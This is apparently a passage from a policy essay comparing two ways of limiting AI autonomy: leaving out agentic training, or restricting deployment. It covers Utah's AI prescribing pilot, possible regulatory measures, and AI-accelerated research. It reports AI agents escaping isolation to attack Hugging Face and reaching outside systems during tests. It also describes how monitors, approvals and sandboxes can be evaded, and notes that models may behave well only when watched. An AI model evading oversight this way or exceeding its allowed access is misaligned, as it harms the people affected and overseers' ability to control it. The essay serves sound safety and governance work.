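Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, came closer to starting with a pure reasoner. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to find faulty code, repair it and write tests, with each task posed as a separate question with one answer. After fine-tuning on 5,000 recorded agent runs, the model completed 48.6% of SWE-bench repairs as an agent, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the component skills carried over. But before that fine-tuning, the model had already trained on about 20 billion tokens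 of synthetic data showing reasoning and agentic interaction. This data was repeated four times and made up roughly half of one training stage.

Agentic skill also transfers to tasks outside a model's training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 coding tasks, in a single pass, improved results on all six outside tests. One of those tests used tasks that take several hours, far longer than any in the training. Someone restoring a model's agentic skill might therefore not need training examples of work that lasts for days.

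Yandex's early model is the main counterevidence, since it lagged well behind its rival despite the same agentic fine-tuning. A model may need less training to become agentic if its pretraining data included examples of agentic behavior. If so, filtering out those examples and omitting agentic training would work better together than separately.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Yandex already has much of what a proper test needs, because it has pretrained base models with and without tool-use records. But it gave both versions agentic fine-tuning before comparing them, so its results show how fast they learn. They don't show what the version pretrained without those records could do with a good scaffold and no agentic fine-tuning.

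A better test would start with a reasoning model pretrained on as few agent records as possible, then give one copy agentic training and another an equal amount of extra reasoning training. Testing both copies on new mathematics and science problems, without tools, would show whether, and by how much, withholding agentic training weakens reasoning. Repeating the procedure with unfiltered data would show how much agentic ability comes from agent records in pretraining.

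Researchers would next spend the same number of days and the same amount of computing on getting the best agent performance from each copy. They would choose each copy's scaffold and prompts on practice tasks, then run the real test once. The effort must be equal because a model that receives too little can look incapable, as o1-preview did until METR adapted its scaffold. The test would need hundreds of tasks, lasting from minutes to several days. If two models each solve about half the tasks, chance typically moves the score gap by about 10 points with 45 tasks, but by about 3 points with 500.

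Finally, the researchers would fine-tune fresh versions of the restrained copy on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records of agents at work, to find out how many it needs to catch up with the other copy. If 100 were enough, leaving out agentic training would restrain only people who cannot modify the model. If the restrained copy were still far behind after 10,000, the restraint might be worthwhile even in an open-weight model. If the two copies performed equally well as agents before any fine-tuning, reasoning training alone would have produced the agentic ability, and the developer would have to limit what the model can access instead.

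## Withholding autonomy in training or in deployment

Limiting what a model can access is a restraint on deployment, meaning how a developer makes a finished model available. A developer that relies on such limits can train the most capable agent it can and sell only a restricted version, while one that relies on training limits never builds the capable agent. Customers might ordinarily notice little difference, because both companies would be selling something that answers questions. The difference would matter much more if someone stole the model or a new chief executive took over.

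### What a developer can restrict

Suppose the company running the blood-pressure trial rents a model that could manage the whole trial by itself. The strictest limit is to give the model no tools, so that it only returns text. A looser limit is to give it read-only tools, which would let it look up patients' readings but not change a dose. Even read-only access to the internet can leak data, because requesting a web page sends information out. A model could put a patient's name in the address, for example. Having the model read stored copies of the pages on a computer with no outside connection would prevent this.

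The developer could instead allow every tool but have a person approve each action. The trial's staff would probably accept this for dose changes, but not for the hundreds of file searches that precede them. A practical version might require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing a patient.

Another option is to end each session after, say, an hour or 100 actions. Limiting actions is safer than limiting time, because an agent can do much of a person's daily work in an hour. The developer could also erase the model's memory between sessions and cap each customer's calls. But a customer's scaffold can keep its own record of the work and move it from one account to another. If a task needs 200 calls and the cap is 50 a day, a customer with four accounts can finish it in a day.

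Finally, the developer can choose its customers, and can enforce that choice as long as the model runs only on computers it controls. In mid-2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its leading models, from customers worldwide on the US government's orders, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. But Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures that reduce one AI risk can worsen another, especially measures that increase control, such as reserving frontier models for governments or trusted parties. For example, fewer criminals would have a capable agent, but the few organisations that had one would gain an advantage over everyone else.

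### An emergency brake outside the model

People also need a way to stop a task that has already begun. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and compared this to an emergency brake.

Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or parameters, yet companies give models sensitive data and important jobs. Nadella therefore wants companies to treat every frontier model as an insider risk, like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies already manage such employees by limiting their privileges and logging what they do. For AI, Nadella would separate the model from both the scaffold and the actions open to it, and keep the controls outside the model. He bases this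 on the 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

In the drug trial, a model might propose dropping the lowest dose. An ordinary program would check whether the model had permission, and a doctor could cut off its access at any time. Both safeguards work without the model's cooperation, whereas Microsoft's draft code of conduct relies on training the model to accept shutdown. If that training failed, the external safeguards would still work, provided the model could not reach the computers that enforce them. Engineers cannot assume such isolation will hold, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated too.

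A brake helps only if someone notices the problem in time. It can't recall an email that has already been sent, and stopping an agent halfway through changing doses could leave some patients on the old protocol and others on the new one. Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, but an agent that works for days would produce more records than anyone could read. Companies could use other models to read them, and Nadella supports having models check one another, but he warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model watching another.

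His proposal does not withhold autonomy. A company could follow all seven of his principles and still let an agent run for weeks. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that a company can grant autonomy and take it back. Microsoft sells business software that could provide such controls, so the argument also suits its commercial interests.

### How each approach would hold up

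The table compares a capable agent under deployment limits with a strong reasoner that never had agentic training. Most entries in the last column are uncertain, because nobody has tested how well a current frontier model would act without that training.

| Event | Capable agent with deployment limits | Reasoner without agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the parameters | The thief has a capable agent at once | The thief has to find a good scaffold or add agentic training |
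| The developer releases the parameters | Everyone has a capable agent | The limit lasts until someone publishes a version trained to act |
| A customer builds a scaffold around a question-answering service | It works well until the developer detects it | It may work poorly at first, and better after adjustment |
| The developer's staff use the model | The limits apply only if the developer imposes them on its own staff | Staff would have to train the model further or build a good scaffold |
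| New managers want to sell agents | They can lift the limits in a day | They need a training run and new tests |
| The developer decides that autonomy is safe | It can loosen the limits gradually and tighten them again | It must train an agent before it can test one |

Limits imposed in training stay with the model's parameters, so they protect against theft and open release better than limits imposed in deployment. How much better depends on the attacker's skill. A criminal who buys a stolen model might not know how to train it to act autonomously, but a government that stole one probably would. After an open release, the protection depends mostly on what the most skilled users can do, because one capable group can train the model this way and share the result with everyone.

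A developer that hosts its model can try to stop customers from running it in their own scaffolds. It can look for signs of a scaffold, such as hundreds of calls that each repeat a growing record of commands and results, and then close the account. But a researcher's long conversation with the model may look much the same, so strict detection would also block some of the scientific work that the proposal is meant to protect.

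Limits on customers don't restrict use inside the developer's company, where the most capable models often are. OpenAI's agents were taking one of the company's own tests when they attacked Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic found the recent cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A developer could put its staff under the same limits as customers and require two people from different departments to lift them. But the engineers who maintain the limits may also be the people who would most like to use the agent. If the model lacked agentic training, they would need computing power and training tasks to add it, so colleagues would be more likely to notice, though these engineers would also be better at adding it than almost anyone else.

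Neither approach would stop managers from adding autonomy later if they changed their minds. Limits in training would delay them, perhaps by only weeks if the company had trained agents before, and the delay would give employees or regulators some time to object. Binding the managers permanently would require a rule they could not change.

Deployment limits are the better choice if the developer later comes to believe that autonomy is safe, because the developer can give the same model a little more freedom, watch what happens and reverse the decision. A developer that had left out agentic training would have to add it first. That training could change the model's goals as well as its skills, so the earlier safety tests would be weak evidence about how the retrained model would behave.

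### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Utah is testing this kind of gradual loosening in medicine. On 5 October 2026, the state began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions to adults. The system uses the patient's medical information and photographs of their face to choose from a list of approved creams and other skin treatments, but it can't prescribe pills. Fixed rules called hard stops make it turn a patient away or pass the case to a person, for example if the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

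ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists 100 patients for the first stage and 500 for the second. The review rules in the table come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Physicians' review | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | At least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no missed hard stops |
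| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions each week, after the AI has issued them | Good results, with no separate figure given |
| After that | Physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month | None: this is the last stage |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes a slightly different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. On either schedule, the AI gains autonomy in the second stage, when it starts issuing prescriptions that nobody has approved individually.

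The first stage provides useful but limited evidence. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Nolla already reports more than 96% agreement in real cases. Agreement also measures only whether the AI prescribes as physicians would, not whether patients' skin improves.

Hard stops are harder to judge from so few patients, because most patients will not trigger one. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger one, and the system catches all 10. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system misses fewer than 26% of such cases. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 such cases without a miss. The state partly makes up for this by having independent auditors stress-test the rules, which they can do with invented patients. But an audit of the rules may not reveal how often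 the system underestimates severe acne in real photographs.

Monthly sampling is slower to catch mistakes. If the AI issues 200 prescriptions a month and 1 in 100 is seriously wrong, a 10% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one bad prescription in a month and about a 70% chance over six months. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes do little lasting harm. The Utah office applies the same reasoning when it chooses pilots. It is less willing to allow a test when the harm from a wrong answer would be worse or harder to undo.

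The state has also set conditions for halting or reversing these steps. If the AI misses a benchmark, it does not advance. A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach immediately suspends the AI's autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Nolla must report any such event within 24 hours. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the uses in Nolla's approved proposal, and Nolla cannot extend the system to another treatment unless all parties sign an amendment. The contract lasts 12 months, and if nobody acts, the permission then expires and the ordinary rules return. By contrast, an AI company's own limits usually last only as long as its managers choose to keep them.

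An earlier Utah pilot shows how such a scheme can go wrong and how a state can correct it. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article by the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was a controlled test of safety and governance. According to Hooper Lundy, reported incidents had posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. The board has since formed a working group that reviews proposals with the state.

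Utah also tightened Doctronic's test. At first, the AI could advance after physicians had reviewed 250 renewals of any kind. Now physicians must review 250 renewals for each group of medications, so a good record with one group no longer qualifies the AI for autonomy with another.

A developer of general agents could copy that rule by granting autonomy for one type of action at a time. In the drug trial, an agent might be allowed to book laboratory time long before it could change a dose. But Utah's method relies on many short, similar cases that a physician can judge quickly. A company that runs three drug trials a year would need more than 30 years to collect 100 cases of an agent managing a whole trial. Good behaviour under review is also weaker evidence if a model can tell when someone is checking. Reviewing a random sample of cases afterwards helps, because the model cannot know which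 ones a physician will read.

### Using both limits

Deployment limits take little work to build because they are mostly ordinary software around an existing model. A developer can lift them for one hospital and restore them the next day. But the ability to act autonomously remains in the model's parameters, so safety depends on keeping those parameters secure and on managers keeping the limits in place.

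Withholding agentic training limits a model's autonomy only as long as that autonomy is hard to elicit. OpenAI's o1-preview needed only a better scaffold to perform better as an agent, while Yandex's small model still lagged after some agentic training. If frontier models are more like o1-preview, leaving out agentic training would delay autonomy only briefly. It could even increase the risk if the developer assumed the model could not act and so neglected security or testing.

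Using both limits would cover some of the gaps in each. Suppose deployment limits alone would stop 90% of customers who try to build an agent, and a lack of agentic training alone would stop 80%. If the two worked independently, 2% would succeed. The figure would probably be higher, because people who are good at evading account limits are likely to be good at building scaffolds too.

A developer could also keep two models. Most customers would use a reasoner without agentic training, and a few approved customers would use an agent under stages like Utah's. A thief who copied the widely used model would not get the agent. The agent's parameters would still need stronger protection, but the developer could keep them on fewer computers and give fewer employees access.

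A developer can add agentic training to a reasoning model later, but it has no reliable way to remove agentic ability from a finished agent. So a developer that is unsure about autonomy keeps more options open by leaving agentic training out of its next model. Deployment limits are the only quick option for agents that companies already sell.

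## Where a rule could separate long reasoning from autonomous action

Utah could write its limits into a contract because it was dealing with one company and one kind of prescription. A rule for all general-purpose models would need a definition of autonomy that works equally well in mathematics, customer service and laboratories. It would have to limit something an inspector can measure. Developers should not be able to meet its wording while still selling an autonomous agent. The rule would also have to permit the long reasoning that supporters of the proposal want to keep.

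These requirements conflict. An inspector can easily count the tokens a model produces, but the count is a poor measure of agency. The model's goals matter much more, but nobody can reliably read them from its parameters. Any workable rule will therefore sometimes restrict harmless reasoning (a false alarm) or allow an autonomous agent (a miss).

### Seven possible measures

The simplest rule would cap how long a model may think, in hours or tokens, before a person has to restart it. Developers already bill many customers by the token, so the records exist. But a cap would interrupt a model working on a proof that takes 30 hours, and it wouldn't stop an agent from using 200 tokens to write a command that wipes a database. A developer could also get around the cap by splitting one long run into hundreds of short ones and passing notes between them.

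Counting tool calls comes closer to measuring action, but a cap of 100 calls would stop a chemist's assistant from looking up 500 boiling points and still let an agent send 10,000 emails with one call that starts a mailing program.

A limit on actions taken without approval follows the definition of autonomous agency most directly, and an inspector could compare the log of actions with the log of approvals. It would wrongly restrict a model that runs hundreds of small calculations on a sealed computer, and it would miss an agent whose user approves actions without reading them or approves a whole campaign at once. Careful approval can also fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checking single actions was not enough for a model built to work alone for long periods, the same model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

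A rule could instead limit a system's ability to change anything outside its own sealed environment. The inspector would list the scaffold's accounts, network connections and editing rights. The rule would cover a laboratory robot even if a technician approved every movement, but not a system that only writes plans for people to carry out. The inspector would also have to test whether the environment is sealed. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as the journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

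A rule could ban memory and goals that persist between sessions. This would stop a mathematics assistant from remembering which approaches failed last week, but it would not stop an agent that does all its damage within a single session. An inspector could find saved notes and standing instructions in a scaffold, but could not find goals that a network learned in training.

The last two measures concern the model itself, and the first is its time horizon. A limit on time horizon would restrict a strong reasoner offered only as a chatbot if the inspector's scaffold let it complete long tasks. It would also miss a capable model that the inspector tested badly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Time-horizon estimates are also too uncertain for a precise legal limit.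 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could not show whether the model exceeded a 16-hour limit. Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. Anthropic (2026) once tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the best public models have since passed that range.

A rule could also depend on whether the model has had agentic training. The inspector would need the developer's training records, and the developer could label tool-use exercises as reasoning training. A strict ban would cover a model that had practised with a calculator just to improve its arithmetic, but would miss a model trained only for reasoning that acts well in a good scaffold, as o1-preview did.

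### Six test cases

Suppose the same frontier model, trained both to reason and to act, is at work in six places:

- Proof: the model works on a theorem for 30 hours without tools.
- Reading: a research assistant reads 300 web pages in two hours and writes a summary. It cannot log in or post anything.
- Sealed code: the model runs three short programs to check a calculation, on a computer with no outside connection.
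- Script: a customer buys a question-answering service and writes a script that calls it 10,000 times in a week. The script runs each answer as a command on the customer's servers and puts the result in the next question.
- Robot: a laboratory robot carries out 200 steps over two weeks, and a technician reads and approves each one.
- Unread approvals: an agent makes 500 changes to customer records in 25 minutes, and an employee approves them all without reading them.

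A good rule would restrict the script and the unread approvals, and allow the rest. Reading the pages would not risk leaking data if the assistant used stored copies. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| The rule restricts | Proof | Reading | Sealed code | Script | Robot | Unread approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than an hour's work per request | False alarm | False alarm | Right | Miss | Right | Miss |
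| More than 100 tool calls per task | Right | False alarm | Right | Miss | False alarm | Right |
| Any action without approval | Right | False alarm | False alarm | Right | Right | Miss |
| Any ability to change outside systems | Right | Right | Right | Right | False alarm | Right |
| Memory or goals that outlast a session | Right | Right | Right | Right | False alarm | Miss |
| A time horizon above eight hours | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Right | False alarm | Right |
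| Any agentic training | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Right | False alarm | Right |
| Outside changes without a tested approval | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

A rule based on a model's time horizon or agentic training treats every use of that model the same way, so it cannot distinguish writing a proof from editing customer records as an agent. The tool-call limit misses the script because the model returns only text, so the developer's log shows no tool calls. That log may not be enough to identify autonomous action, since a hospital could make 10,000 harmless model calls to sort 10,000 research abstracts. The inspector has to look at what the script does with the model's answers.

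A rule that limits outside changes misclassifies only one case, the robot, and allowing changes that a person has approved corrects this. But that exception would also allow the system whose requests are approved unread, so the last row adds a test of the approver. Inspectors could plant requests that anyone reading them would refuse, such as deleting every customer's record, and block the software from carrying them out. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of such requests would miss five in a row only 0.03% of the time, so if an employee approves all five, the inspector can treat the system as having no approval. Inspectors could also check the log for approvals made too quickly, since 500 in 25 minutes leaves three seconds for each.

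A perfect score on six cases is weak evidence, because anyone can tailor a rule to cases they already know. The combined rule still misses harmful advice that people follow on trust. It also allows a search in a sealed environment to produce something dangerous. Claude's attack on HAWK, for example, might have been dangerous if anyone had been using HAWK.

### Grading autonomy by the user's role

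A rule could also set different requirements for different levels of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. It cites the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation as evidence that a scale can support regulation. But a car can take far fewer kinds of action than a general-purpose agent, so levels of driving automation are easier to define.

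*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies them to the blood-pressure trial.

| Level and user's role | How the trial would run |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The manager runs the trial and asks the agent for help with particular jobs |
| 2. Collaborator | The manager and the agent divide the work, and the manager can take over any part |
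| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks the manager for advice; the manager can pause it and request changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions, such as changing a dose |
| 5. Observer | The agent runs everything; the manager can read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This supports the idea that a developer could restrict a model's autonomy while keeping its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the restriction would still work when a customer runs the model in their own scaffold.

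"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model with particular prompts and tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Evaluators would first run the agent without help and rate it level 5, the highest, if it reached a set success rate. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reached that rate.

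That test partly measures competence. If two agents never ask permission, one that fails half its tasks would get a lower level than one that succeeds, though neither is under any restraint. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI, so a group of agents could direct and approve one another's work at a low official level with no person involved. To prevent this, a rule would have to specify a human approver.

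The combined rule from the test cases resembles level 4, except that the law would specify which actions need approval. Its main weakness, which Feng and colleagues identify, is that an agent that needs only a simple click to proceed can be about as risky as one that needs no approval. They ask how designers can prevent rubber-stamping but don't offer a solution. Planted requests would be one way to detect rubber-stamping.

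The existing scales also don't share a vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A law that used "consultant" without defining it could permit much more autonomy than its drafters intended.

### How current laws treat autonomy

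The EU's AI Act uses autonomy to help define what counts as an AI system. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. CEDPO's *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a guide from a confederation of data protection organisations, concludes that ChatGPT meets this definition simply by producing an answer that no person specified exactly. By this low standard, a model that writes a proof and an agent that runs a drug trial are both autonomous to some degree.

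The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the Commission's text of *Article 51*, as amended up to July 2026, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold would apply equally to a large agent and to a large model that only reasons. The Commission can also designate other models, and may consider their autonomy and tools in deciding whether to do so.

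Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. They can follow the EU's code of practice to show compliance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them always to consider four risks, including loss of control. They must also consider a model's affordances. A developer could respond by limiting autonomy, but it could also rely on better monitoring.

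Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the powers described in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. Shortly before then, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports (Uuk, 2026). Officials could use these powers to investigate a dangerous agent, but the powers don't require a person to approve the agent's actions.

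The EU AI Act comes closest to limiting autonomy where it requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement. This requirement depends on a system's purpose, so it can cover software that only gives advice and exclude an agent that does ordinary office work. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

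The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (2025), likewise defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Autonomy matters more in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the listed causes include autonomous cyberattacks. Even so, the law mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

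### What the companies' own policies do

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets a threshold for systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation" and deception. Anthropic promises to publish reports on these systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that all developers make a strong case that their systems will not commit sabotage, which might involve restricting what the systems do inside the company. However, Anthropic doesn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

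Another Anthropic threshold concerns AI that could replace the company's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outside inspector with less access to the model would probably find the decision even harder.

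OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control into three tiers, based partly on autonomy. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide what it is doing. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. It will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. In its separate Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research subject, not as a risk it formally tracks, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

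One of the tracked risks does include autonomy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and now sells the model as an agent. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

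Feng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a sign of danger. These laws and policies use autonomy to decide which models need tests, reports or safeguards, but none sets a general limit on how much autonomy a system may have. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, instead argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would restrict the intelligence that the proposal to withhold autonomy tries to preserve.

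### Who should have to comply

The combination that fails least requires a person's approval for changes outside a sealed environment and tests whether that person reads the requests. On its own, this rule would also cover an ordinary spam filter, which moves messages without approval, so it needs to be narrowed. It could apply only to systems built on models above a modest time horizon, say one hour. Uncertainty in the measurements would matter much less at that level, since the best public models are now far above it. A mistake would also do less harm, because a model just above the line could still reason for as long as its user wanted.

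A rule attached to the model would be the easiest to enforce, because only a few companies make frontier models. But it would restrict long reasoning, such as work on a proof, along with autonomous action. A rule attached to the scaffold would apply in software that the model cannot alter, which is where the approval step belongs. But a customer can write a scaffold in an afternoon, so inspectors could not license them all.

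The main duty should therefore fall on the operator, whoever runs the scaffold and gives it accounts, money or equipment. The operator decides whether to require approval and employs the person who gives it. In the script case, the operator is the customer, who knows what happens to the answers. The developer should have supporting duties to measure the model's time horizon, search its logs for signs of hidden scaffolds and cut off operators who break the rule.

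EU law already has a similar role, the "deployer", but the European Commission's text of *Article 3* excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so it would not cover a hobbyist running an agent at home. With open-weight models, there may also be no developer watching the logs and no way to find the operator. Limits on agentic training are then one of the few remaining restraints, even though they do badly in the table.

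A developer that runs its own agents is the operator and should need the same approvals as a customer. A rule that applied only after a model's release would not have covered the internal test in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

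## Whether reasoning models without autonomy could still speed up AI research

Such approvals would hinder developers most in research on their own next models. The speed of that research affects every other danger, because the faster models improve, the less time people have to test each one before the next arrives. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 expert workshop, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D). By that definition, a model can help automate AI R&D without acting on its own. If models' advice alone made AI research much faster, a developer that withheld autonomy could still reach more dangerous models almost as soon as one that allowed it.

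### A loop in which people launch every experiment

Suppose a developer wants to train its models with less computing power. A researcher gives a reasoning model the results of earlier experiments, and the model suggests changes to the training method and writes code for each. The researcher reads the code, picks the most promising changes and starts small training runs to test them. The researcher then gives the results to the model, which interprets them and suggests what to try next.

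The table compares this arrangement with an autonomous agent on a project that would take 100 hours without AI. The hours are invented, and any job that AI takes over gets done ten times as fast.

| Work | No AI | Reasoning model; people launch experiments | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing code | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Launching runs and fixing faults | 40 | 40 | 4 |
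| Waiting for the computers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading results | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total hours** | 100 | 64 | 28 |

The totals follow from a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The reasoning model takes over 40 of the 100 hours, so f = 0.4. With s = 10, the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. For the agent, f = 0.8 and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even with an infinitely fast reasoning model, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

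As in laboratory science, the agent's advantage shrinks when experiments are slow. If waiting for the computers took 80 of the 100 hours, and the other jobs each took a quarter as long as in the table, the speed-up would be 1.1 with the reasoning model and 1.2 with the agent.

A developer could also let an agent launch the experiments, with a person approving its actions. Suppose the agent issues 400 commands during the project and a researcher spends six minutes checking each. The checks add 40 hours, so the project takes 68 hours, slightly longer than if people had launched the experiments themselves. If the researcher instead clicks "approve" after five seconds each time, the checks add only about half an hour. The project then runs almost as fast as it would with an autonomous agent, but the approvals provide almost no protection.

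Approving 40 whole experiments instead of 400 commands would add only four hours and keep the speed-up at about 3.1. But even a careful reviewer would have trouble judging some experiments. The reviewer could fairly easily see that a script will contact another company's computers, but would find it much harder to see that a change in training will give the next model an unwanted goal.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

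METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence about a real developer. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

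The public part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

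The 80% covers AI of every kind, and METR's public findings do not separate autonomous agents from assistance. METR did find, however, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right, progress doubled while people were still directing the most important work.

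But those people were not approving every command. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company's own records suggest that this autonomy made a large difference. The amount of code each engineer merged stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, when engineers either didn't use Claude or copied its suggestions. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code, and rose faster in 2026, when models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

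Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. This is the best evidence that a developer would lose much of the speed-up by withholding execution. But models also became much better at programming over the same years, and nobody has published a test of how fast Anthropic's engineers would work if they had to copy and paste suggestions from today's Claude.

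A company can also miss this kind of acceleration if it watches only for AI that replaces its researchers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

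### Google's different answer

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the new model scored above that trend. Google attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

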